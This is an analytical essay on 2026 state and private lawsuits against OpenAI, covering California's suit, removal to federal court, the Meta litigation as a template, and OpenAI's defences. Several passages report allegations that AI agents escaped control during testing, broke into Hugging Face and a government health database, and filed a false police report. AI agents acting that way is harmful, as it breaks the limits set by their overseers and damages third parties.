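California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, is almost entirely about agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack on Hugging Face was therefore foreseeable. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer.

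California's complaint includes a new allegation that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The significance of that figure depends on what OpenAI counted, which could include anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to one breaking into a company. OpenAI said in October that it had found nothing close to the July incident, which could be true even if there were 80 other incidents.

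Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four nonprofits against five AI companies, cites September press reports that AI agents tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library and got into an Australian government health database. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If California obtains the full records, the eight states that sued in October may be able to use them to show what OpenAI knew when it described its testing to the public.

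California has a better statute for this kind of case. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and OpenAI tests models as part of its business, so the state avoids much of the argument about whether a test occurs in trade. California also sues under its public nuisance law, which applies even when no customer is involved. Because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, a local judge would have fewer doubts about regulating its research than a judge in Iowa or Idaho.

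The case was less than three weeks old in early December, too recent for a decision on whether OpenAI broke the law.

Four days before California sued, the nonprofits had filed a case in the same court under the same Unfair Competition Law. They named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and blamed an Anthropic model for a false report to the Philadelphia police. Because their suit names several companies, it avoids the objection that a court would be making rules for only one. But unlike California's attorney general, private plaintiffs under that law must show that they themselves lost money or property because of the conduct.

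## Why the states sued separately in their own courts

The eight attorneys general filed separate lawsuits, although they could have sued together, as 33 states did when they sued Meta in federal court in 2023. They used the same outside lawyers and, in many passages, the same words. Eight judges will therefore apply eight different laws to much the same account of what OpenAI did. Florida had already made similar claims in June, so Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of the same questions at the same time.

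### The attorneys general's reasons

At the press conference in Iowa, Brenna Bird said that separate suits let each attorney general use their own state's consumer fraud law, Opsahl reported. She also said there was "power in numbers" against a company as big as OpenAI. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted Nebraska parents on the jury that would decide how much harm Nebraskans had suffered. Kris Kobach of Kansas said the states were suing now because members of Congress had introduced more than 150 bills on the subject and most had not even had a committee vote.

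Bird's point about state law is only part of the explanation. States can enforce their own consumer laws in a joint federal case, and the states that sued Meta did so. They could sue in federal court because they also accused Meta of breaking a federal children's privacy law, and a judge who hears a federal claim can usually decide related state claims. News reports describe only state claims in the October suits. Without a federal claim, a group of states cannot easily sue in federal court, and no state's trial court is a natural place to enforce seven other states' laws. Once the attorneys general decided to rely on state law alone, they had little choice but to sue separately.

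Hilgers may not get a jury for every claim, because a judge, not a jury, normally decides whether to grant an injunction. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act calls for "equitable proceedings", which in Iowa means a trial without a jury. Local jurors are likely to matter more in Arkansas, which is also suing for negligence.

Three of the states sued outside their capitals: Arkansas in Faulkner County, Nebraska in Buffalo County, and West Virginia in Mason County, which has about 25,000 people. Any jurors would normally come from those counties. The attorneys general do not appear to have explained these choices publicly.

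### The outside lawyers and their fees

Iowa hired Kibler Fowler & Cave, a Los Angeles law firm. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), a letter of 29 April, Bird's chief deputy, Steven Blankinship, asked a council of state officials to approve the firm. The same firm probably represents the other seven states, since all eight share counsel, but the letter concerns only Iowa.

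Blankinship wrote that the claims were new, that no court had yet decided such a case and that a lawsuit would take a lot of work. He also expected "complex antitrust questions", although news reports mention no antitrust claim in the October suits. The letter shows that Iowa was preparing for a possible lawsuit more than five months before it filed one, and well before the Hugging Face break-in.

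Iowa proposed to pay the firm a contingent fee, a share of any money the state recovers, with no fee if it recovers nothing. Blankinship did not give a percentage. Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* describes contracts in other cases that typically set the fee at 20 per cent.

A different firm, Chicago's Keller Postman (2026), represents Florida. Florida law limits contingent fees to 25 per cent of the first $10 million recovered, with lower rates above that and a cap of $50 million on the total fee.

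These arrangements let small offices take on large companies. Hilgers told Bloomberg Law that his consumer team has six or seven lawyers. But lawyers paid a share of the money have more reason to pursue a large payment than a safer ChatGPT, because an injunction brings in no money to share. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that governments may hire lawyers on this basis in public nuisance cases if government lawyers keep control of the case, including any settlement. Courts elsewhere have generally taken a similar view.

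### How a company moves a case to federal court

A company sued in state court can move the case to federal court, a step called removal, without asking permission. It files a notice in the local federal court, normally within 30 days of formally receiving the complaint, and sends a copy to the state court, which must then stop work on the case. If the state objects, it can ask the federal judge to send the case back, or remand it, and the company has to show that the federal court has the power to hear the case.

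Removal could help OpenAI considerably. A panel of federal judges can send similar federal cases from around the country to one judge, who manages them until they are ready for trial, but nobody can combine cases from different states' own courts. If OpenAI got all eight cases into federal court, it might be able to fight most of them as one.

The company needs a legal ground for removal, and the usual grounds work poorly against a state that sues under its own laws.

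| Ground for removal | What the company has to show | Difficulty when a state is suing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal claim | The plaintiff is suing under federal law | The state has pleaded only state law |
| State claim that depends on federal law | The claim raises an unavoidable, disputed federal question that is important enough for a federal court | Few state claims meet all the conditions |
| Complete pre-emption | Congress has replaced state law so fully that any claim on the subject is federal | The Supreme Court has recognised this for only a few statutes |
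| Parties from different states | The plaintiff and the defendant are citizens of different states | A state is not a citizen of any state |
| Class Action Fairness Act | The case is a large class action or has at least 100 plaintiffs | The Supreme Court held in 2014 that a state suing alone does not count as a mass of plaintiffs |
| Work for the federal government | The company was acting under a federal officer's direction | Selling ChatGPT to the public is not government work |

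OpenAI cannot move a case to federal court just because it plans to argue that Section 230 or the constitutional right to free speech defeats a state's claim. Federal judges decide whether a case belongs in their court by looking at what the plaintiff has claimed. If the cases stay in state court, state judges will therefore be the first to rule on those defences.

### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

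Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He later widened it to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). On 1 June he sued five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County, a largely rural part of central Florida. The complaint has ten counts under Florida law and alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13, according to PPC Land.

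One of Florida's counts gave OpenAI a possible argument for moving the case to federal court. Florida alleges that the company broke the state's consumer protection statute by collecting data from children under 13 without the notice and consent that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires. The count is brought under the state statute and uses COPPA as a standard of conduct. Similarly, a tenant who sues under a lease that requires the landlord to follow the city's fire code is enforcing the lease, even though the judge has to read the fire code to decide the case.

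OpenAI removed the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that this count brought the whole lawsuit there. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Eight days later, Florida asked her to send it back. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case (Mealey's, 2026, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*).

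Florida had stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claim. OpenAI replied that the count arose under federal law anyway, and that applying COPPA to AI services was a new question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The argument had some basis, since a ruling on how COPPA applies to chatbots could affect every AI company, and federal courts sometimes accept state claims that depend on an important federal question. But the Supreme Court has applied that exception narrowly. In 1986 it held that relying on a federal drug-labelling law was not enough to bring a state negligence claim into federal court.

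Cannon sent Florida's case back to state court in September. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), she found that a federal court has no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law, so Florida could use COPPA's standard without turning its own claim into a federal one. She also found that complete pre-emption did not apply, meaning that Congress had not made children's online privacy an exclusively federal subject.

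The detour took about ten weeks. Less than three weeks after Mealey's reported the decision, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, restrict OpenAI's development of new models.

Florida's case against Meta shows why its choice of claims against OpenAI mattered. The state had sued Meta in a federal court in Florida, relying directly on COPPA. The federal panel moved the case to California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was handling hundreds of related suits. She refused to return it to Florida for trial because COPPA cases generally have to be filed where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. Against OpenAI, Florida relied on much the same privacy standard through its own statute and kept the case in its local court.

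### Whether OpenAI can still remove the eight cases

OpenAI does not appear to have moved any of the eight cases to federal court so far. If the states formally delivered their complaints soon after filing them on 14 October, its 30 days to do so ran out in November. The deadline would be later in any state that took longer. A state could also give OpenAI another chance to move its case by amending the complaint to add a federal claim.

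Cannon's decision does not bind other federal judges, and an appeals court is unlikely to review it because a company usually cannot appeal a remand for lack of jurisdiction. But her reasoning for remand would apply at least as strongly to a complaint that does not rely on COPPA.

Montana may be the most vulnerable of the eight states to having its case moved to federal court, because its privacy law refers companies to COPPA for handling data about children under 13. OpenAI could argue that Montana's claim therefore depends on a federal question. The same argument failed in Florida, and if it failed again, it would probably delay the case by no more than a few months.

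### What the states gain from separate cases

Separate cases give the states several chances to win. If each state had a 30 per cent chance and the results were unrelated, OpenAI would have only about a 6 per cent chance of winning all eight. Its actual chance would be higher because the complaints share evidence and arguments, so a weakness that defeats one is likely to damage the others. But the judges and statutes differ, so a loss in one state would not necessarily decide the other cases.

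The rules about repeated lawsuits also favour the states. If Iowa lost, Kansas could still try to prove the same facts, because Kansas was not part of Iowa's case. But if Iowa proved that OpenAI had made a particular misleading statement, many state courts would let Kansas rely on that finding without proving it again. Judges can refuse if this would be unfair, for example if OpenAI had already won on the same point elsewhere. A finding under Iowa's law would help Kansas only where the two states' statutes set the same legal test.

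In discovery, each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. OpenAI may face eight sets of demands and have to defend its confidentiality claims before eight judges. If it has to hand over messages about GPT-4o in one case, the states' shared lawyers will know what to request in the other seven. They may be able to use the same copies if the first judge's confidentiality order permits.

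All this adds to the pressure to settle. Kobach compared the October suits to the states' litigation over opioids and tobacco. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in its own court in 1994, and dozens of states followed. Four states settled separately, and in 1998 the largest companies settled with the other 46. None of those states had to win a final judgment first. However, the tobacco companies faced far more states than have sued OpenAI, and decades of public health research had established that cigarettes kill, while the evidence that ChatGPT causes deaths is much weaker.

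### The risks of separate cases

OpenAI could receive conflicting orders. For example, an Arizona judge might require it to check users' ages with identity documents, while a Nebraska judge might apply a law limiting the data companies may collect about minors and order it not to keep those documents. OpenAI could try to satisfy both orders by deleting each document immediately after checking it, or by running ChatGPT differently in each state, as websites already do with age checks. Varying ChatGPT by state would be much harder if an order concerned how OpenAI trains a model that everyone uses.

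Results may also differ between states. A parent in Kansas and a parent in Idaho could have read the same web page and had the same experience with ChatGPT, yet only one state might win. Some of these differences are legitimate, because legislatures are entitled to protect their residents differently, but a difference is harder to defend if it arises only because two juries disagree about the same evidence.

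Suing separately makes more work for both sides and for the courts. Eight judges may have to decide whether Section 230 protects ChatGPT, and eight sets of appeals could follow. The states reduce their share of the work by using the same lawyers and text, and a contingent fee would protect Iowa's taxpayers from most of the risk. OpenAI's lawyers can reuse their work too, but they have to win repeatedly. An early loss for one state would also hurt the other seven, since judges often read one another's decisions even when they do not have to follow them.

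Copying also helps OpenAI if one judge finds that a shared passage is too vague or misdescribes a source, because OpenAI can then point out the same fault in every complaint that contains it.

### The private cases in California

By contrast, many of the suits that families and other individuals have brought against OpenAI are now before one California judge, in proceeding number 5431. California allows its courts to combine related cases from different counties in this way. The judge can rule once on common questions and usually picks a few cases for early trials, which help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

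MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* identifies seven early suits by the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center. They include claims of wrongful death, assisted suicide, defective products, negligence and breaches of consumer law. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits in California's courts before October. The organisation expects the four suits it filed on the same day as the states to join the coordinated proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

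The private plaintiffs rely on a different rule to stay out of federal court. A person from Ohio who sues a Californian company can normally expect it to move the case to federal court, because the two sides are citizens of different states. But the company cannot use that ground when it is sued in its home state's courts. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so suing there protects the families from the most obvious ground for removal to federal court.

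Coordinating lawsuits avoids much repetition and helps small law firms share the cost of experts, but it also makes more claims depend on one judge's rulings. If that judge decided that ChatGPT was a service and not a product, every coordinated claim that depended on product law would be at risk, at least until an appeal. When states sue separately in their own courts, a similar ruling in Arkansas would not bind a judge in Idaho.

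The families and the states can still help each other. The families have chat logs and witnesses, and they have to address causation in detail. The states have investigative powers and can win their deception claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. California's early trials could produce testimony from OpenAI's staff before any of the eight state cases reaches a jury.

In mid-October, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), published by the site Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counted around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in the United States. The site's list of state suits mistakenly includes Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI.

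### The other official actions

The largest coalition of attorneys general has not sued. On 12 June 2026, it sent OpenAI a subpoena for internal documents on subjects including user data, the safety of minors and advertising. New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

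According to theinnovationattorney, one attorney general usually coordinates a joint investigation of this kind, and the group sends a single subpoena so that every member can use the same evidence. This is much cheaper than eight separate lawsuits, but it takes longer to produce public results because investigators normally keep documents confidential and the group has to agree on what to do with them.

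*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* puts the coalition at 42 states. Nine states, including Florida, had sued by then. Those figures total 51, so at least one state must have been both investigating and suing, unless the 42 include Washington, DC, or a US territory. Early reports did not list every member of the coalition, so they do not show how many of the eight states in the title belong to it.

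The Federal Trade Commission's reported demands of 14 October are also part of an investigation, not a lawsuit. The FTC can require a company to produce documents and ask a federal court to enforce the demand. It may share what it receives with state attorneys general who agree to keep it confidential. But it usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive statement unless the company also broke a specific rule, such as the one on children's privacy. State consumer laws generally allow penalties for a first violation, so the states' cases would still matter if the FTC acted.

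Texas sued nine days after the eight states. It filed in state court and named Altman as well as OpenAI, Law360 reported. Texas accuses the company of breaking consumer protection laws with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Its claims closely resemble those in the October suits, but the Texas case will have its own judge and schedule. Naming Altman puts more personal pressure on him, though Texas will probably have to show that he took part in the alleged deception or controlled it.

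### Why only eight states filed together

Few attorneys general have publicly explained why they did not join. The number who filed is a poor measure of how many are worried about ChatGPT, because 42 signed the December 2025 letter about sycophancy and a coalition of about the same size is investigating OpenAI.

At least twelve states had sued OpenAI by early December, including California and Oregon, which filed in November. Nine have Republican attorneys general and three have Democrats, but Democratic attorneys general from New York and Colorado are helping to lead the investigation. So far the parties seem to disagree more about how quickly to sue than about whether to investigate OpenAI.

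Party affiliation does not fully explain which states sued, either. Only Republicans signed the August letter about the Hugging Face hack. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, names Florida, Texas, and six of the eight October plaintiffs among the signatories. Those states had all sued by the end of October, but other signatories had not. Alabama, for example, issued a subpoena under its own deceptive trade practices law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026).

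A state that waits can learn from the documents and rulings in the first cases before deciding whether to sue. It may also share in a settlement, since a company that pays to end this kind of litigation usually wants as many states as possible to give up their claims. The main risk of waiting is that legal time limits could bar claims about OpenAI's earliest statements, although the company can agree to suspend those limits while an investigation continues.

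## The cases against Meta as the model

Seven weeks before they sued OpenAI, all eight states joined a settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. State attorneys general had accused Meta of designing its apps to keep children hooked, collecting their data illegally and misleading parents about the risks. Bernard and Hendrix wrote that the deal "may have only whetted the appetite" of attorneys general for suing technology companies.

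### The suits and the first verdicts

The Meta cases grew out of a leak in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and the US authorities. One slide, from 2019, included the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. That November, a group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram.

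Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta on 24 October 2023, after almost two years of investigation. Thirty-three states, including Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia, filed a joint federal case. Florida filed its own federal case, and the other eight attorneys general sued in their local courts. New Mexico sued separately that December.

New Mexico's case was the first to reach a jury. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, built the case by having a team pose as children on social media and record the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response, Fortune (2026) reported. At the trial, which began in Santa Fe in February 2026, the state contrasted Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety with internal research the company had kept secret. A lawyer for Meta replied that the state had to prove an intentional lie, and that no witness or document had done so. On 24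 March, after a day of deliberation, the jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, according to *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026).

The act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so the jurors had to decide how many violations there had been. The state proposed one for each of Meta's 208,700 average teenage users in New Mexico, on each of two counts:

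- The state's request: 208,700 × $5,000 × 2 = about $2.09 billion
- The jury's award: 37,500 × $5,000 × 2 = $375 million

A juror later said that 37,500 was the panel's estimate of how many of the state's teenagers may have been affected, Quartz reported. That is a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). The state would then have about 150,000 teenagers, well below the 208,700 users in its calculation. Some teenagers may have had several accounts, so counting accounts could have penalized Meta more than once for the same child. The New Mexico Department of Justice cites 75,000 violations because it adds together the 37,500 violations on each of the two counts.

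The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found that negligent product design by Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had contributed to a girl's mental health problems. It awarded $4.2 million against Meta, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). The gap between the two awards shows why a company might fear a state's lawsuit more than a family's. The girl's award covered one person, while New Mexico could multiply its penalty by tens of thousands.

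Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard New Mexico's public nuisance claim without a jury in May. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people and made child sexual exploitation easier, and he ordered Meta to establish a $567 million fund (Hendrix, 2026). The fund is to pay for five years of remedies, including $420 million for treatment (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan compares it to paying for an environmental clean-up, whereas the jury's penalty punished past misconduct.

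Biedscheid also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month on Meta's platforms, restricted its AI chatbots and required warnings. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reported that he refused to order a redesign of the algorithms that choose what users see. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reported that his order protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta, and that the company says it will appeal. A higher court could reduce or overturn New Mexico's win.

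### The settlement of August 2026

The joint federal case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. In the first week, jurors heard from the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, and from current and former employees who had designed the apps or studied teenage users. Lawyers also expected to call Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Meta settled on 26 August.

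Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement, unlike the New Mexico verdict, is not a finding that Meta deceived anyone. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) said the deal still needed court approval. Two days later, China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the main agreement.

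#### The money

News reports give several totals for the Meta cases because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $375 million | The New Mexico jury's penalty |
| $567 million | The New Mexico judge's fund |
| $942 million | Both New Mexico sums, which are separate from the settlement |
| $12.19 billion | Meta's guaranteed payments over ten years to 47 states, Washington, DC, and three territories |
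| $17.1 billion | The most Meta would pay them if its rivals accept similar terms |
| About $18 billion | That maximum plus a separate deal with Texas worth more than $1 billion |

The guaranteed money is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Florida and New Mexico did not join it. Yet it seems to be the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from those with the tobacco companies, according to an expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026).

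States can spend the money on programmes such as after-school activities and mental health care for young people. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, and its legislature and governor will decide how to use much of it.

#### The design changes

For users under 18, Meta agreed to:

- limit use to two hours a day and block it from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions
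- silence notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours
- hide the number of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- offer a feed that no algorithm has personalised
- respond within six hours to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

Within a year, Meta must also be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. An injunction bars it from making misleading statements about its safety features.

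The states got more from Meta on time limits by negotiating than New Mexico got from its judge, since 90 hours a month is about three hours a day. But the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, Jennifer King of Stanford University said in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn’t* argued that Meta had avoided a drastic redesign and pushed much of the work onto parents. Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law, also complained about the burden on parents.

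#### Enforcement

Meta and a committee of up to six state attorney general offices will choose an independent auditor, who can inspect the company's raw data and internal documents and question its staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will have to rely on officials to tell them whether the protections work.

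#### Terms that depend on rivals

Meta owes roughly $5 billion of the headline sum only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap take on equivalent duties and comparable payments. In that case, Meta's daily limit for teenagers also falls to one hour and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The rivals could take on the duties through a settlement, a new law or verified voluntary compliance.

On the day of the deal, Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, even though it would have to pay more if they did. Meta may have calculated that losing teenagers to less restricted apps would cost it even more.

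Other clauses prevent any one state from making a very different deal. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one of the states, all of them get those terms within 30 days. If a state gives one of Meta's rivals an easier deal on comparable claims, it has to offer Meta the same deal.

The tougher limits could also lapse if a new competitor appears. The competitor would need to have at least five million teenage users and half an hour of use a day for four months in a row, and to work much like the existing social media apps. ChatGPT probably has enough teenagers, but OpenAI puts their average use at under 15 minutes a day, and a chatbot does not work much like Instagram.

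### The states' method

Behind the Meta cases was a method that other states can copy:

1. Get hold of internal documents. Haugen's leak gave the states a start, and their investigations and lawsuits produced more.
2. Compare the documents with what the company told the public. In New Mexico, this comparison was at the centre of the trial.
3. Sue over deception and harmful design. The New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) says it based its claims on Meta's own design choices and statements, "not user content", which helped it to get past Section 230.
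4. Try the first cases before local juries. A verdict gives both sides a price to negotiate from.
5. Settle for money and changes to the product.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* accurately calls New Mexico's case against Meta the template for the October suits. New Mexico sued alone in its own court under state law, with help from Motley Rice, a private law firm that had worked on the states' tobacco cases. The eight states have made similar choices. But the larger sum came from the joint federal case against Meta, and a settlement on that scale would require many more states to negotiate with OpenAI together.

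The October cases could also take years. New Mexico's suit against Meta took about 27 months to reach a verdict, and at that pace the October cases would reach verdicts in early 2029. The joint suit against Meta settled after 34 months, which would mean August 2029 for these cases. Shared lawyers and the rulings against Meta might speed them up. King told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers will not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy".

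### What carries over to ChatGPT

Of the claims against Meta, those about its statements to parents apply best to OpenAI. New Mexico argued that Meta told families its apps were safe while its researchers were finding problems, and the eight states say much the same about OpenAI. The verdict also suggests that a state can win a large penalty without naming each affected child, since the jurors relied on an estimate.

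Meta lost in New Mexico even though scientists still disagree about how social media affects adolescents' health. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. A jury can find that a company hid what it knew without resolving that scientific disagreement. This should encourage the eight states, because there is even less research on chatbots.

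The states' complaint about children's data also resembles one in the Meta case, and they could ask OpenAI for the same kind of age checks that Meta accepted. Since OpenAI already estimates users' ages, the negotiations would mostly be about how accurate the estimates must be and how quickly the company must act on them.

The argument about engagement applies less well to OpenAI. The states accuse both companies of designing products to be hard to stop using, but a two-hour daily limit would not affect the average teenager on ChatGPT, only those who talk to it for hours. Hiding likes and offering an unpersonalised feed would do nothing, because ChatGPT's conversations have neither. The settlement also has no terms that clearly address sycophancy. New Mexico's restrictions on Meta's own AI chatbots are a closer model, though they come from one judge's order, which Meta plans to appeal.

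Meta's deal does offer a way to meet OpenAI's objection to rules for one company. The states could make some of OpenAI's duties depend on whether Google, Anthropic and other chatbot makers accept them too. That would be harder to arrange than it was for social media, because Meta's settlement names three rivals, while anyone with enough computing power can run a chatbot on a downloadable model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

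#### Who wrote the words

Meta could put some of the blame on the strangers who solicited children on Instagram. If ChatGPT tells a teenager to hide a suicide plan, the words come from OpenAI's product and no other person is in the conversation, so a jury may find it easier to hold the company responsible.

But the same difference makes a pattern harder to prove. Jurors can open Instagram and see the endless feed that every teenager saw. They would need a large sample of conversations or OpenAI's test results to see a pattern in ChatGPT's replies.

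#### Private conversations

New Mexico's investigators could pose as children and wait for strangers to approach them. Testers can also pose as teenagers on ChatGPT, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did, but they may not talk the way real teenagers do. Real teenagers' conversations are stored in their accounts and on OpenAI's computers.

A court can order OpenAI to produce some ChatGPT conversations. In January 2026, a federal judge in news publishers' copyright case against the company upheld an order to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. If the states won a similar order, they would have better evidence of what ChatGPT said to users than New Mexico's investigators could get by posing as children. But the states would be asking to read teenagers' private messages, and their lawsuit is partly about teenagers' privacy.

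#### Internal documents

The attorneys general who sued Meta could start from the documents Haugen leaked. No leak of comparable size has shown what OpenAI's researchers told its managers about teenagers, and the results of the joint investigation are not public.

Meta's research was also powerful evidence because the company had kept it secret from parents. OpenAI has published accounts of some of its failures, so the states cannot present those failures as secrets.

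#### A product that keeps changing

Infinite scroll and like counts were part of Instagram for years, so jurors in the Meta cases could judge features that were still in use. OpenAI replaces its models every few months, so the model that gave the disputed replies may have been out of use for four years by the time a jury hears one of the October cases.

#### The number of states

Meta paid to settle with 47 states, Washington, DC, and three territories in one agreement, and with Texas in another. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). A deal with the eight states that sued in October would protect OpenAI much less, because many other states would still be suing or investigating it. OpenAI therefore has a reason to wait until more states are ready to negotiate,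 unless an early verdict makes waiting look more expensive.

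## OpenAI's legal defences

Stanciuc and Levy reported that OpenAI, in its public reply to the eight states, said no system is perfect and ChatGPT has protections many rivals lack. The company also said in that reply that policy should cover the whole AI industry, "not just one company". In earlier suits, OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said it had trained ChatGPT to respond better to signs of distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

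These statements would not defeat a lawsuit by themselves, but they could help OpenAI against some of the claims. Negligence law requires reasonable care, so a jury could accept that ChatGPT sometimes fails despite sensible precautions. Admitting imperfection helps less against a deception claim, because the states can ask whether OpenAI was equally frank with parents before they let their children use ChatGPT.

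Being more careful than rivals is also useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

The call for industry-wide rules is mainly a political argument. OpenAI can't escape liability just by showing that other companies did the same thing, and a state can choose to sue one company first. A judge might still consider the argument when writing an injunction, since strict limits on ChatGPT alone could send teenagers to a chatbot with fewer protections.

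### Altman's remark to Politico

Ten days before the states sued, Politico published Sam Altman's remark about accepting "some bad things happening". Opsahl reported that Brenna Bird responded for Iowa, "we refuse to accept that", and accused technology companies of using children as "lab rats".

Altman had been talking about who should control AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, he said he would not give up its benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He was arguing against the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should keep it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". But he made an exception for the gravest dangers, including a serious loss of human control over AI.

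In context, the remark is less callous than Bird made it sound, and none of the reported passages concerns children. The remark also resembles the legal test for an unfair practice, which weighs a product's benefits against its harms. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, accepted at the same press conference that AI would do "remarkable things", including curing cancer. But the test also depends on whether the injured people could have avoided the harm, and a 14-year-old in distress may be less able to avoid it than an adult who falls for a scam.

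Altman's exception for loss of control could cause him more trouble. The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. A state could argue that OpenAI took the kind of risk that Altman calls unacceptable.

### Which claims the defences could defeat

Reports up to early December 2026 do not describe any formal answer by OpenAI in the eight cases. Evidence of its likely defences comes mainly from Florida's suit and from private lawsuits.

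| Defence | Where OpenAI has raised it | Threat to the deception claims | Threat to the design, negligence and nuisance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | The Raine family's suit | Very small | Small, except where ChatGPT repeats other people's text |
| Free speech | Apparently in a private suit over the Florida State University shooting | Small for advertising | Serious for orders about what ChatGPT says |
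| Misuse and lack of causation | The Raine family's suit and a private suit over the shooting | Small, because most of these claims require no proof of injury | Serious |
| Federal override | Only to argue that Florida's suit belonged in federal court | Small unless Congress acts | Moderate for orders about developing new models |

The deception claims are the states' strongest because they concern OpenAI's own statements to customers. The company's main defences to them are that the statements were true, were puffery or didn't matter to anyone's choice.

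### Section 230

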